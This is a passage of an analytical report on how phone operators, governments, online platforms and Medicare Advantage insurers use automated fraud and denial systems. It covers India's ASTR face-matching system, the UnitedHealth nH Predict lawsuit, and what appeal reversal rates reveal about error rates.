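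A deposit could be a compromise, since it would reduce the company's loss if Ruth didn't pay. Companies may worry that asking for one would drive customers away. The Austrian authority accepted a similar argument about energy, because it thought a supplier that made new customers pay in advance would probably be less competitive. That objection is weaker if the company asks for a deposit only from people it would otherwise refuse. Ruth might well pay one to get her phone while the credit agency corrects her file, if the company returns the money once the file is corrected.

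## What happens when a system wrongly blocks or cuts off a phone number?

A phone company can also cut off a service that a customer already has. Say Ruth gets her contract after all. She moves her SIM card into the new handset and signs in again to her bank, email and work accounts, each of which texts her a code. The company's fraud software detects a SIM in an unfamiliar device and a dozen codes within an hour, and suspends her number.

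A customer whose number is wrongly suspended can't approve a bank payment that needs a code sent to that number, and her employer can't call her about a shift. In some countries a phone with a suspended SIM can still call the emergency services, but they may be unable to call her back. She also can't use the phone to complain to her phone company.

*Why is the phone number deemed to be used abnormally* (Oliver, 2026), a post on a technology site, describes a similar case in which Taiwan Mobile suspended a customer's number just after he switched to a new iPhone. To restore it, he had to take two identity documents to a shop and pay a deposit of NT$2,900. The post suggests that a burst of verification codes triggered the suspension, but this is a guess, and the story is second-hand.

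### How operators and governments flag numbers

Operators mostly look at how a customer uses the number. Oliver lists warning signs such as making many calls in a short time, hanging up after one ring and repeatedly moving a SIM between handsets. All of these can be innocent. A courier makes dozens of brief calls a day to strangers, and someone who repairs phones may test several with the same SIM.

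Police forces and banks also report numbers that turn up in fraud cases. These reports are usually stronger evidence than a pattern of calls, but they can still be wrong. A criminal can make someone else's number appear on the victim's screen, and the victim then reports an innocent person's number.

As with credit checks, even a very accurate detector will flag many honest customers. In a hypothetical country with 10 million phone numbers, criminals use 0.5% of them, or 50,000. The detector catches 90% of those numbers, or 45,000. It also wrongly flags 0.2% of the other 9.95 million, or 19,900. About 31% of the 64,900 numbers it flags therefore belong to honest customers.

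The share of flagged people who are innocent rises if fraud becomes rarer. With only 10,000 fraudulent numbers, the same detector would catch 9,000 and wrongly flag 19,980, so 69% of the people flagged would be innocent. A government that reduces fraud should therefore become more careful about acting on a flag alone.

A second check can prevent most of the harm if people respond to it. Suppose the operator asks every flagged customer to prove their identity. If 90% of the 19,900 innocent customers do so in time, 1,990 lose their numbers. If only 70% do, 5,970 lose them. A clear notice and a reasonable deadline can therefore matter as much as the software's accuracy.

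### India's face-matching system

India has the best-documented example of flagging on a national scale. Its Department of Telecommunications uses a system called ASTR to look for people who obtained SIM cards under false identities.

The Hindu explained in 2023 how ASTR works. Operators give the department their subscribers' photographs and details. ASTR maps 68 features of each face and groups faces that match by 97.5%. It then compares the names and other details in each group, allowing for small differences in spelling. If one face appears with several names or dates of birth, ASTR flags the phone connections.

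The system has found large-scale fraud. Entrackr, an Indian business news site, reported that one person had acquired 6,900 connections. But a person whose photograph appears under different names may be innocent. A woman who changed her surname when she married may hold an old SIM in one name and a new SIM in another. Police in Punjab found about 500 connections with one person's photograph and different personal details. That person could be the fraudster, or could be an ordinary customer whose picture a dishonest dealer had reused, in which case the customer's own number would be grouped with the fakes.

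Software can also confuse two strangers. The 97.5% threshold sets how alike two faces must look to count as a match, and doesn't measure how often a match is wrong. The Department of Telecommunications' undated description of the system, *ASTR*, puts the number of connections analysed at 1.34 billion. That many photographs form about 900 quadrillion pairs. If the software wrongly matched one pair in a trillion, it would produce roughly 900,000 false matches. Comparing names would not remove them, because two strangers nearly always have different names and would look like one person with two identities.

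The department says ASTR has high precision and high recall, meaning that it flags few innocent people and misses few fraudsters, but gives no figures for either. It also says the software copes with tilted faces, different skin tones and headgear such as turbans and burqas. The Hindu, however, noted that poor lighting and ageing cause errors, and that studies of facial recognition in India had found different error rates for men and women.

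### What the disconnection figures show

By May 2023, according to Entrackr, ASTR had assessed more than 870 million connections and flagged 4.087 million of them. Operators had disconnected 3.661 million after verification and were still processing the rest. The department later gave figures of 6.7 million flagged and 5.9 million disconnected.

By July 2026, the number of disconnections had reached 8.8 million, according to The Free Press Journal's *DoT's AI-Powered Crackdown Disconnects 88 Lakh Suspicious Mobile Connections*. In October, a minister gave a lower figure of 8.2 million, according to Prokerala's *Govt disconnects over 82 lakh fraudulent mobile connections via ASTR* (2026). He may have used an old figure, or the department may have restored some numbers or changed how it counts them.

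Operators disconnected about 90% of the suspected numbers in the first phase, but that rate doesn't show how often ASTR was right, because people can fail reverification by not taking part. The government's July statement said that the 8.8 million connections were cut off "after failing reverification". In May 2024 the department gave operators 60 days to reverify some 680,000 numbers that AI had flagged, and The Tribune reported that it would disconnect any number whose holder did not complete the process. Under that rule, a migrant worker who misses the text message loses his number just as a fraudster who ignores it does. If 5% of the 8.8 million connections belonged to honest people who missed a deadline, 440,000 numbers were cut off by mistake.

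The count of phone numbers that stayed connected is no better as a measure of false positives. In December 2023 MediaNama, a news site on digital policy, reported 6.7 million suspected connections and about 5.5 million disconnections. The department's later page lists the same number of suspected connections but 400,000 more disconnections, so many of the phone numbers still working in December 2023 had probably not yet been cleared.

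Operators had also cut off 5.09 million connections by 15 July 2026 on the basis of 1.118 million reports from the public, more than four for each report. The department says it analyses the reports together and does not act on single ones. Some of the additional disconnections may come from checks on linked numbers. Communications Today describes instructions under which operators reverify all connections associated with one reported by the police or a bank. An honest relative of a fraudster could have to prove her identity because of such a link.

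A disconnection can also affect accounts linked to the number. In 2023 the government gave banks, payment services and social media platforms the disconnected numbers so that they could remove those numbers from customers' accounts. Someone who gets her number back after a mistake may still have to register it again with each service.

### Steps and deadlines in India's rules

On 17 August 2026 the Department of Telecommunications issued a circular, *Instructions for reverification of existing mobile connections* (2026). It mainly enforces an older rule that nobody may hold more than nine mobile connections, or six in Jammu and Kashmir, Assam and the North-East.

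Operators upload their subscriber records to the government's Digital Intelligence Platform, which groups the connections that appear to belong to one person, though only "on a best-effort basis". Since 23 August the platform has also supplied a photograph of each person who has reached the limit. Operators must download the photographs daily and, since 24 August, use them to identify customers who ask for another SIM.

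At first, operators could make this check the day after activating a connection, but had to suspend any connection over the limit immediately until someone resolved the issue. They had until 30 November to build the check into sign-up, so that they could refuse the extra SIM before activating it. Mondaq's *Overview Of Telecom User Identification Guidelines* notes that operators can no longer rely mainly on the customer's own declaration of how many connections she has.

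The circular sets no deadline for resolving a suspension and contains no exemptions of its own. For customers who already hold too many connections, it refers operators to a letter of 7 December 2021. Onmanorama (2021) reported that the letter required operators to stop outgoing calls and data within 30 days and incoming service within 45, and to deactivate the connection within 60 days if nobody came forward to verify it.

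The limits are 5, 10 and 15 days if the police or a financial institution has flagged the number, or if the operator has identified its holder as a nuisance caller. Customers who are abroad and roaming, in hospital or physically disabled get another 30 days, though it is unclear whether this extension applies to these shorter limits. Operators must regularly remind customers of the deadlines and tell them why they are restricting the service.

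The deadlines probably still apply. The Department of Telecommunications' *Circulars/Notifications/Presentations/Others* lists the 2021 letter under the new User Identification Rules, which took effect on 21 August 2026. But the department's *Subscriber Verification* shows another instruction with the same title, issued in February 2022, which may have changed some details.

The new rules add a quicker procedure for SIM cards that an operator issued without properly identifying the customer. Corpseed's *Telecommunications User Identification Rules 2026 Explained*, a summary by a compliance consultancy, says the government can order an immediate suspension and require a new biometric check. If the customer does not complete the check in time, the government can order disconnection.

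A separate set of rules covers numbers that allegedly endanger telecom security, for example through fraud. According to *Telecom Cyber Security*, the Department of Telecommunications' guide to these rules, the government normally gives the person notice and seven days to reply. If it considers immediate action necessary in the public interest, it can suspend the number without notice, as long as it records its reasons.

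| Reason for the flag | What happens | Who deals with an objection |
|---|---|---|
| Customer already holds too many connections | Outgoing service stops within 30 days and incoming within 45; disconnection within 60 if nobody comes forward | The operator, by reverifying the customer |
| Report by police or a bank, or nuisance calls | The same steps within 5, 10 and 15 days | The operator, by reverifying the customer |
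| New SIM takes the customer over the limit | Immediate suspension until someone resolves the issue | The department's regional unit |
| Operator did not identify the customer properly | Immediate suspension if the government orders it, then a biometric check | The operator, for complaints about the check |
| Alleged threat to telecom security | Seven days to reply, or suspension without notice | The central government, within 30 days of its order |

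### Who has to prove what, and to whom

Under all these procedures, the customer bears most of the burden of proof. The department or operator can begin the process on a suspicion, and a customer who doesn't respond may lose her number.

Expecting Ruth to provide the proof is fairly reasonable when the question is who she is, because she can easily show her face and her documents, and the operator can't establish her identity without them. It is much less reasonable when someone accuses her of fraud. She can hardly prove that she did not make a fraudulent call, whereas the operator holds the call records and is better placed to find out.

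A customer has 30 days to object to a security order, but the deadline can be hard to meet because the period starts when the government issues the order, not when she learns of it. If the suspension came without notice, she may find out only when her phone stops working, and a text message explaining why would not reach her on the suspended number.

According to Mondaq, amendments made in 2025 let one order cover both the phone company and other services that use the number to identify customers. The August 2026 version of the department's guide still includes the 30-day objection, so a legal commentary on Mondaq seems to overstate the problem when it argues that these customers have no way to challenge the restriction. But the commentary is right that affected customers should receive a copy of the order, since they need to know what they are objecting to.

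A customer can also go through reverification without any person considering her case. Under the 2026 rules, holders of Aadhaar, India's biometric identity number, normally prove their identity through an electronic match. If ASTR flags such a customer by mistake, a successful match corrects the error quickly without anyone needing to review it.

Human checks matter more when a biometric match fails. Corpseed says that people without Aadhaar, and holders whose biometrics do not work because of an injury or impairment, can instead have a verifier compare their face with their documents and a live photograph. The operator must offer another biometric method to people who can't have their face captured, and may send someone to the customer's address.

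This safeguard covers only errors about identity. The August circular makes the department's regional units responsible for deciding all issues that arise from the limit on connections. It does not require an official to speak to the customer, and it does not specify whether the official should make a fresh decision or only check the count. Objections to a security order go to the central government, which issued the order.

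India has at least dropped its plan for a shared biometric database, which would have given every phone user a single ID and could have spread mistakes further. The database was in the draft rules but not the final version, according to Hindustan Times' *Government scraps plan for shared biometric database of telecom users*. The rules provide for alerts when someone requests a new SIM or a disconnection in a customer's name. If a dealer had reused a customer's photograph, she could learn about the extra SIM from an alert before the system flagged her. Photo matching across operators continues under the August circular.

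### Redress in China, Vietnam and the United States

China's Anti-Telecom and Online Fraud Law, in force since December 2022, gives customers clearer rights on paper. Article 11 requires operators to verify a suspicious user's identity again, with checks that match the level of risk. They may restrict or suspend the service if the user does not complete the checks or fails them. Under Article 32, whoever imposes a restriction must tell the person affected the reason, how to seek a remedy and what material to submit. The person can complain to the body that made the decision, which must maintain a complaint channel, look into the complaint promptly and lift the restriction at once if the complaint is justified.

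The duty to tell customers what material to submit is especially useful. Vodafone did not tell Mr P this when it refused him a contract. But the Chinese law does not set a fixed deadline for an answer or expressly require a person to decide the complaint.

Since 15 June 2026, Vietnam has required anyone who moves a SIM to another device to confirm their identity with a facial check within two hours, whether or not there is any suspicion. Vietnam Law Magazine's *Biometric re-authentication required when changing devices* says that failing to do so can lead to a one-way suspension and eventually to termination of the service.

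Everyone who changes phones has to take the check, so being asked to take it doesn't mean someone is suspected of fraud. The check can still cut off many honest people, because almost everyone who changes phones is honest. If two million people changed phones in a year and 1% missed the two-hour limit, 20,000 would face suspension, about as many as the fraud detector wrongly flagged in the earlier example. Some of them might have a broken camera, or have changed phones just before boarding a flight.

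The US rules concern blocked calls, where the number still works but some of its calls do not get through. A doctor's surgery that rings hundreds of patients about their appointments can look like a spam caller. Under the Federal Communications Commission's rules as they stood in 2025, a phone company that blocks calls must publish a single point of contact for complaints about errors, and may not charge callers to dispute a block. If the company accepts that it made a mistake, it must promptly stop blocking the calls. It may not block emergency calls to 911.

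The company must also give a status update within 24 hours if the dispute is about whether a caller's number is genuine, but the update need not resolve the dispute. The surgery may have to complain separately to every phone company that blocks its calls. Like China's rules, these rules do not expressly require a person to make the second decision.

### Whether to suspend before review

The main argument for suspending a number before a review is that fraud happens quickly. A fraudster given 30 days' notice can keep calling victims until it ends and then discard the SIM. Indians lost more than 228 billion rupees to telecom-related fraud in 2024, according to the minister's October speech. The Press Information Bureau's *Digital Intelligence Platform Driving Decisive Action Against Telecom Frauds* (2026) credits risk-based interventions with preventing 14 billion rupees of potential fraud.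 That is the government's own estimate, and it doesn't show how much of the benefit depended on acting before a review.

The argument for reviewing a case before suspending a number is that a wrong suspension can do harm the operator can't undo. By the time the number is restored, its owner may have missed a job interview or made a payment late. Even a short interruption can cost someone income, as it did for the drivers whom Uber's software suspended for suspected fraud.

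In the example with 64,900 flagged numbers, suppose a review takes two days. If the operator suspends everyone first, innocent customers lose 39,800 days of service in total. If it reviews first, the 45,000 fraudulent numbers stay active for another 90,000 days in total. On these figures, suspending first looks better if a day of fraud does at least as much harm as a day without a phone.

But the two-day review is an assumption, and it is less likely to hold if the operator suspends the number before reviewing the case. An operator that reviews first leaves fraudsters on its network until it finishes, so victims, banks and the government will all press it to hurry. If it suspends first, a delay mostly harms the customer, who has little influence. If the review took ten days, innocent customers would lose 199,000 days of service.

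An operator could immediately suspend only the 30,000 numbers with the strongest evidence of fraud, such as reports from several victims. If 2% of those suspensions were mistakes, 600 innocent people would lose service before a review. The other 19,300 innocent people would keep their service while they responded to a notice, and the operator would still immediately stop 29,400 of the 45,000 fraudulent numbers. This works only if the operator can tell strong evidence from weak, and a face match on its own should probably count as weak.

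Which services the operator suspends also matters. Stopping only outgoing calls and messages prevents a fraudster from contacting new victims by phone, while an honest customer still receives her bank codes. India's 2021 schedule starts this way. Blocking only outgoing traffic would be less effective against a criminal who uses the number mainly to receive codes for fake accounts, so the operator might have to block those messages too. It has no similar reason to block emergency calls.

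India's rules already follow some of this logic, since they allow less time when the police or a bank has reported a number. Immediate suspension is also easier to defend for a tenth SIM activated the day before, because the customer has probably not yet given its number to her bank or employer. It is hardest to defend for a number that someone has used for years, when the only evidence is a pattern that software found suspicious. In that case the operator should review the evidence before suspending the number. If it suspends an established number in an emergency, a rule could require it to restore service automatically unless a person confirms the suspension within, say, four hours, which would give the operator a reason to review the case quickly.

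## How do appeals work at other firms, and how often do they succeed?

Phone companies rarely publish how many customers appeal or how often they win. Public records are much larger for online platforms in the EU and for the private insurers that run part of Medicare, the US health programme mainly for people aged 65 and over. Reviewers in both sectors change a large share of the decisions that people challenge. It is much harder to tell how many of the decisions that nobody challenged were wrong.

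### How platforms must handle an appeal

The EU's Digital Services Act of 2022 lets people challenge a platform's decision to remove their post, suspend their account or leave up something they reported. For example, if Ruth sells second-hand furniture through Instagram and the platform's software closes her account for fraud, she can challenge that decision.

Article 20 gives a user whose account is closed the right to an internal appeal. According to the text in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, the platform must reverse the closure if the complaint shows that the user's conduct did not warrant it. It must do so "without undue delay", but the passage sets no number of days. Whatever the platform decides, it must give the user reasons and explain how to take the dispute further.

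The platform must also take these decisions under the supervision of "appropriately qualified staff", and not solely by automated means. Verfassungsblog (2024) argues that this wording seems to leave room for staff to supervise at a higher level rather than read every complaint. On that reading, software could reject Ruth's complaint while a qualified employee monitored the system as a whole.

Platforms have a financial reason to prefer the looser reading. Users made 165 million internal appeals in about two years, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). That is roughly 226,000 a day. If each took five minutes to read, the platforms would together need about 2,700 people working seven hours a day, every day. This would be expensive, but some of the world's largest companies might be able to afford it.

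The platforms reversed almost 50 million decisions, or 30% of those that users appealed. Nearly all platform moderation enforces the companies' own terms. In the first half of 2025, only 1% of decisions concerned content reported as illegal. An appeal is therefore usually about whether the platform applied its own rules correctly, much like a complaint about a phone company's lending criteria.

### Taking a platform to an outside body

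Article 21 lets Ruth take the dispute to an independent body certified by a national regulator. She does not have to complain to the platform first, according to the Czech Telecommunication Office's *Out-of-court dispute settlement body*, and she will not have to pay the platform's costs if she loses. All but small platforms must engage with the process in good faith, but the body's decision does not bind them.

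Appeals Centre Europe, one of these bodies, covers Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and two smaller platforms. Its *Transparency Report* (2026) counts more than 24,000 disputes between April 2025 and March 2026, of which about 12,400 were eligible. Submitting a dispute is free, and a decision took 65 days on average. The reviewers check whether the platform followed its own policies, and they take human rights into account.

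They need to see the disputed content to do this. If the platform doesn't supply it within 30 days, they may rule in the user's favor by default, without judging whether the platform was right.

| Type of decision | Number | Share of all decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed the content and disagreed with the platform | 1,714 | 17% |
| Reviewed the content and agreed with the platform | 1,193 | 12% |
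| Found for the user by default | 7,378 | 72% |

Reviewers disagreed with the platform in 59% of the cases they could review, which is the report's headline figure. Including default decisions would raise users' success rate to 88%, but that figure would mostly reflect how often platforms failed to send the content.

Appeals Centre Europe has reviewed the content in only a small share of eligible appeals against account suspensions. Since June 2025, individual users have asked it to review more than 14,000 suspensions, of which over 5,000 were eligible. By the end of March, it had reviewed the content in fewer than 150 of the eligible cases, and had overturned the platform's decision in about a third of those it reviewed. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, supplied content in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 eligible cases.

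The large number of complaints could mean that platforms banned many people by mistake, or just that many suspended users were glad of a new way to object. The few reviewed cases can't show which explanation is right, because the platforms determined which cases reviewers could examine. For instance, Meta might find it easiest to supply content that clearly violated its rules.

Winning an appeal does not guarantee that the platform will change anything. TikTok suspended a Romanian user's account for hate speech, but the reviewers found that the post had not degraded anyone from a protected group. TikTok then told them it had implemented their decision. But three campaign groups received more than 1,000 decisions about reported hate speech that platforms had left online, and Appeals Centre Europe knows of only a handful that the platforms implemented. A default decision may help Ruth even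 less, since it contains no finding that she was innocent of fraud.

### Denials and appeals in Medicare Advantage

More than 30 million Americans get their Medicare benefits through Medicare Advantage, a system of private insurance plans. Before some treatments, the patient's doctor or hospital must ask the insurer for approval, known as prior authorisation. The insurer may refuse to cover a treatment it decides is not medically necessary.

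The fullest figures, for 2024, come from KFF, a US health policy research organisation. Its *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) reports that insurers fully or partly denied 4.1 million requests, or 7.7%. Patients and their doctors appealed only 11.5% of those denials. The insurers fully or partly overturned 80.7% of the denials that were appealed.

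KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) reports 2025 figures that the largest insurers had to post on their websites. For non-urgent requests, Medicare Advantage insurers denied 12% and reversed 67% of the denials that people appealed. The reversal rate was 47% in Medicaid plans, which cover people on low incomes, and 43% in plans sold on the federal insurance marketplace. The 12% denial rate is not directly comparable with the previous year's 7.7%, because the newer figures cover fewer insurers, leave out urgent requests and weight the results by enrolment.

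None of these figures separates decisions made with AI from the rest. They cover all denials, including those in which a doctor read the file and used no software. A bill in Congress would require Medicare Advantage insurers to report how many requests they approved or denied using technology such as AI. Without such a count, the reversal rate can't show whether AI makes more mistakes than people.

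Insurers reverse denials much more often for some types of care than for others. The US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG) examined requests from June 2024 for admission to skilled nursing facilities, where patients recover after a hospital stay. Its report, *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*, found that 19 insurers denied 12% of them. Patients and their doctors appealed 18% of the denials, and the insurers reversed 95% of those. For long-term care hospitals, the same insurers reversed 36% of appealed denials, according to HHS OIG's *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care*.

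The inspector general was especially concerned about naviHealth, a UnitedHealth Group subsidiary that reviews requests for several insurers. It handled half of the nursing requests and denied 14% of them, compared with 11% for insurers that reviewed requests themselves. When patients appealed naviHealth's denials, insurers reversed 97% of them.

### The lawsuit over nH Predict

naviHealth is also at the centre of a lawsuit about a prediction tool called nH Predict. The tool compares a patient with a database of about six million others and estimates how long the patient will need to stay in a nursing facility. In November 2023 the families of two patients sued UnitedHealth in Minnesota, alleging that it used these estimates to end coverage too early.

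One patient, Gene Lokken, broke his leg and ankle at 91. According to his family's account in Medscape's *UHC Accused of Using AI to Skirt Doctor Orders, Deny Claims*, the insurer decided he could go home, although a therapist had noted that his muscles were still weak. It rejected his appeal. He stayed in the facility until his death about a year later and paid around $150,000. The other patient, Dale Tetzloff, was recovering from a stroke. His appeal extended his covered stay from 20 days to 40, but his doctor had recommended 100, and he paid about $70,000.

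In appeal statistics, the first case would count as an upheld denial and the second as a successful appeal. Yet each family says the insurer owed the patient far more care than he got.

The families also allege that the tool has a "90% error rate", a figure that has spread widely online. HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* explains that this is the share of challenged denials that reviewers reversed. According to the complaint, only about 0.2% of patients appealed. At those rates, 10,000 denials would lead to 20 appeals and 18 reversals, which is very little evidence about whether the other 9,980 denials were correct.

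UnitedHealth Group denies that the nH Predict tool decides anything. In its *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), the company says that care coordinators, usually nurses or therapists, use the tool to plan for a patient's discharge. It says these coordinators can approve coverage, but only doctors can deny it, after reviewing the patient's records and without relying on the tool.

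Even on this account, the tool could influence when coverage ends, because coordinators also use it to help choose when to review whether a patient still needs the facility. An earlier review gives the insurer an earlier chance to stop paying. HEALTH CARE un-covered reports that internal documents show naviHealth set a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1% of the tool's projections, and that staff who missed it risked discipline. If that is right, coordinators had good reason to follow the projections even though they had formal authority to disagree.

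The inspector general's 97% figure does not settle the dispute, because it covers requests for admission, not decisions to end a stay. UnitedHealth Group also says coordinators stopped using nH Predict for admission requests in May 2023, a year before the period the inspector general examined. If so, the figure is evidence about naviHealth's reviews but not about nH Predict.

In February 2025 a judge dismissed most of the claims in the case because federal Medicare law overrides them. He let the families argue that UnitedHealth had broken its contracts, which said that clinical staff and doctors would make the decisions. The families now have to show that the company broke that promise, but they don't have to prove that every denial was medically wrong. An operator's AI principles would be much more useful to Ruth if they were part of her contract.

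The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026), issued in March, requires the company to disclose how nH Predict works and whether its designers meant it to replace doctors' decisions. The company must also hand over its internal AI Review Board's records about the tool, but not its source code. In September the court gave the families until 14 October to submit expert evidence (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota (2026)). As of October the court had not decided whether the families could sue on behalf of all affected patients.

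Other insurers face similar claims. On 30 October, patients suing Cigna over an automated tool asked a California court to let them represent three million people (Hoff, 2026, *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit*).

### Laws that require a clinician to decide

Since these tools came into use, lawmakers have tried to ensure that a qualified person makes the decision. Federal rules now forbid Medicare Advantage insurers from basing decisions on an algorithm instead of the patient's individual circumstances. They also require a physician or similarly qualified professional to review any denial made on medical grounds.

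Some states have passed their own laws. California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, which took effect in January 2025, lets only licensed physicians and other qualified health professionals deny coverage on medical grounds. Such laws probably do little for Medicare Advantage patients, since federal law overrides most state rules on their plans, but they can protect people with other kinds of insurance.

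These rules are stricter than the UK's Article 22C because a clinician has to act before the insurer denies care, even if the patient never complains. They also specify the reviewer's qualifications. But a doctor who approves a denial in seconds could still technically comply.

### What a reversal rate can and cannot show

Suppose an insurer refuses 1,000 claims. Patients appeal 100 of them, and reviewers reverse 80. The 80% reversal rate covers only the appealed refusals. It would match the error rate for all 1,000 only if the 900 unchallenged refusals contained the same proportion of mistakes.

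Assuming for now that every review is correct, anywhere from 8% to 98% of the insurer's refusals could have been wrong. The share would be 8% (80 mistakes) if all 900 unchallenged refusals were right, and 98% (980 mistakes) if all 900 were wrong.

The same calculation works for any firm. With *N* refusals, *A* appeals and *R* reversals, the lowest possible share of wrongful refusals is *R/N*, and the highest is (*R* + *N* − *A*)/*N*. The gap between them is the share of refusals that nobody appealed. A firm can therefore learn more about its errors if more people appeal, but measuring the reversal rate more precisely would not narrow the gap.

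Medicare Advantage insurers issued 4.1 million denials in 2024. About 470,000 were appealed, and about 380,000 of those were fully or partly reversed. If all the appeals were decided correctly, between 9% and 98% of the denials were at least partly wrong. The range is wide because most denials were never appealed, so the reversal of about four in five appealed denials doesn't show that four in five of all denials were mistakes.

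An insurer could narrow this range of 8% to 98% by checking a random sample of the refusals that nobody appealed. Suppose it checked 100 of the 900 unchallenged refusals and found 20 mistakes. It could then estimate that about 180 of the 900 were wrong. Adding the 80 successful appeals would give about 260 mistakes, or 26% of all refusals. Allowing for chance in the sample, the true figure would probably be between about 19% and 33%.

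All this assumes reviewers are right, which they may not be. A reversal also doesn't always mean the first decision was unreasonable. KFF points out that the original request for treatment may have lacked the documents needed to justify it. Similarly, a reviewer who sees Ruth's lease could overturn a refusal that was reasonable given the file her phone company had. In such a case, the best remedy may be to ask for the document before refusing, rather than to change the software.

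### When few decisions are reversed

The insurers that the inspector general studied reversed 43% of appealed denials for inpatient rehabilitation overall, but individual insurers' rates ranged from 14% to 86%, according to the American Hospital Association.

The insurer that reversed 14% of appealed decisions may have decided accurately the first time, or its reviewers may mostly have repeated the first decision. Suppose two insurers each receive 100 appeals, of which 60 deserve to succeed. One has careful reviewers, who reverse all 60 decisions. The other gives its reviewers a few minutes per case, and its reversal rate is only 14% because they miss the other 46 mistakes.

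Outside review can help show whether an insurer's decisions are accurate or careless. In Medicare Advantage, an appeal that the insurer rejects goes automatically to an independent reviewer, without a new complaint from the patient. Medicaid and marketplace plans do not forward rejected appeals automatically. The inspector general has suggested that the prospect of independent review encourages Medicare Advantage insurers to examine appeals more closely. Their higher rate of reversing denials may therefore partly reflect better review.

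The published percentages may mix internal and external appeals, because the government's guidance is for insurers to combine all levels of appeal in a single figure. Separate figures would show how often independent reviewers found mistakes that the insurer's own staff had missed.

### Who appeals, and why most people don't

People are more likely to appeal if they are sure the decision was wrong, have the documents to prove it and have a doctor willing to help. That would make the reversal rate higher than the share of mistakes among all refusals.

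But many people with good cases may never appeal. The families suing UnitedHealth allege that the company relied on patients' "impaired conditions, lack of knowledge, and lack of resources", as quoted in Fierce Healthcare's *UnitedHealthcare hit with class action over alleged use of AI*. That is one side's claim about the company's motives, though a 91-year-old with a broken leg would plausibly struggle with the paperwork. *Medicare Advantage Prior Authorizations Surge Amid New CMS Rules and Legislative Reforms*, a summary by the medical billing firm Sunknowledge, reports that an earlier KFF survey found many people did not know how to file an appeal.

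There is some evidence that many people who don't appeal would have won. Between 2019 and 2024, the share of Medicare Advantage denials that people appealed rose from 7.5% to 11.5%, while the reversal rate stayed above 80% every year. If people had at first appealed only the strongest cases, the reversal rate should have fallen noticeably as more denials were appealed. This evidence is weak, because insurers may also have changed which requests they denied.

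How often people appeal also varies between insurers. In 2024, people challenged 19.9% of denials by CVS Health but only 1.6% of those by Kaiser, which generally runs its own hospitals. Kaiser's patients may have been more satisfied with its decisions or found them harder to challenge.

Users can often appeal a platform's decision in a few clicks, so many of these appeals are probably weak. That alone could explain why platforms reverse 30% of appealed decisions while Medicare Advantage insurers reverse about 80%. The gap doesn't show that platforms make better decisions. Figures from outside bodies also depend on who complains. About half of the decisions that Appeals Centre Europe made after reviewing content concerned reported hate speech that a platform had left up. Campaign groups submitted many of those cases, and presumably chose posts that they thought clearly broke the rules. The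 59% figure is therefore a poor guide to Ruth's chances of recovering a suspended account.

### How phone companies compare

The UK column below covers refused credit and ordinary complaints, since these are the appeals for which phone companies and Ofcom describe a procedure.

| | Platforms in the EU | Medicare Advantage insurers | UK phone companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline | Internal appeals: "without undue delay" | First decision: 7 days since 2026, or 72 hours if urgent | No fixed date for a credit appeal; an ordinary complaint can go to a dispute scheme after six weeks |
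| Reviewer | Qualified staff must at least supervise | A physician or similar professional must review denials on medical grounds | Three offers a person; Vodafone doesn't promise one |
| Reasons | A reasoned decision on the complaint | A written explanation of the denial | Sometimes only that the customer did not meet the criteria |
| Outside body | A certified dispute body, if the user applies; not binding | An independent reviewer, automatically if the insurer rejects the appeal | A dispute scheme or the financial ombudsman, if the customer applies |
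| Published data | Numbers of appeals and reversals; statistics on outside disputes | Denial rates, reversal rates and response times | No reversal rate for automated decisions |

No sector is best on every point. A phone company must comply with its dispute scheme's decisions, while a platform can ignore an outside body. Medicare patients get the most reliable access to outside review because they don't have to ask for it, but the reasons for a decision can reach them late. When an insurer stops covering a stay in a nursing facility, the patient first gets a notice that coverage is ending and, according to UnitedHealth Group, gets the detailed explanation only if she appeals.

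Platforms and phone companies differ most in the data they publish. Freshfields notes that platforms must even report statistics on disputes that go to outside bodies. Phone companies generally don't publish how many applications their software refuses, how many customers appeal, how many refusals staff reverse or how long this takes. They don't publish such figures for phone numbers suspended by fraud software either. Vodafone warns that few credit appeals succeed but gives no figures.

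Yearly totals of appeals and reversals would reveal very little to fraudsters. Phone companies would need to publish these numbers as well as percentages, because percentages alone don't show how many people appealed. The US rules for 2025 let insurers report only percentages, so an insurer with a reversal rate of 0% might have rejected thousands of appeals or received none.

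## Do human reviewers correct a machine's mistakes?

Reviewers can overturn a machine's correct decisions as well as its mistakes, so a reversal rate measures how often they change decisions but not how often they are right to do so. Whether they do more good than harm depends partly on how many of the decisions they review are wrong.

### When review reduces errors

Let *e* be the share of the machine's decisions that are wrong. Reviewers fix a share *c* of those mistakes and spoil a share *w* of the correct decisions. Review reduces errors only if

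*e* × *c* > (1 − *e*) × *w*

Suppose a phone company's software gets 5% of its decisions wrong, and reviewers fix 60% of the mistakes but wrongly change 5% of the correct decisions. If they review every decision, the error rate rises from 5% to 6.75%. If they review only appeals, and 30% of the appealed decisions are wrong, the error rate among those appeals falls from 30% to 15.5%.

| For every 10,000 decisions checked | Wrong before review | Fixed | Spoiled | Wrong after review |
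|---|---|---|---|---|
| All decisions | 500 | 300 | 475 | 675 |
| Appeals only | 3,000 | 1,800 | 350 | 1,550 |

The reviewers are equally skilled in both cases. They do harm when they check everything because correct decisions outnumber wrong ones 19 to 1, which gives them many chances to change a correct decision to a wrong one. With these values of *c* and *w*, review helps only when more than about 7.7% of the decisions are wrong.

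Reviewing appeals also reduces the company's overall errors, though only a little. Suppose 500 of its 10,000 decisions are wrong, and customers appeal 600 decisions, including 180 of the wrong ones. Reviewers correct 108 of those mistakes but wrongly overturn 21 correct decisions, so the total number of mistakes falls from 500 to 413. Of these, 320 remain because nobody appealed them.

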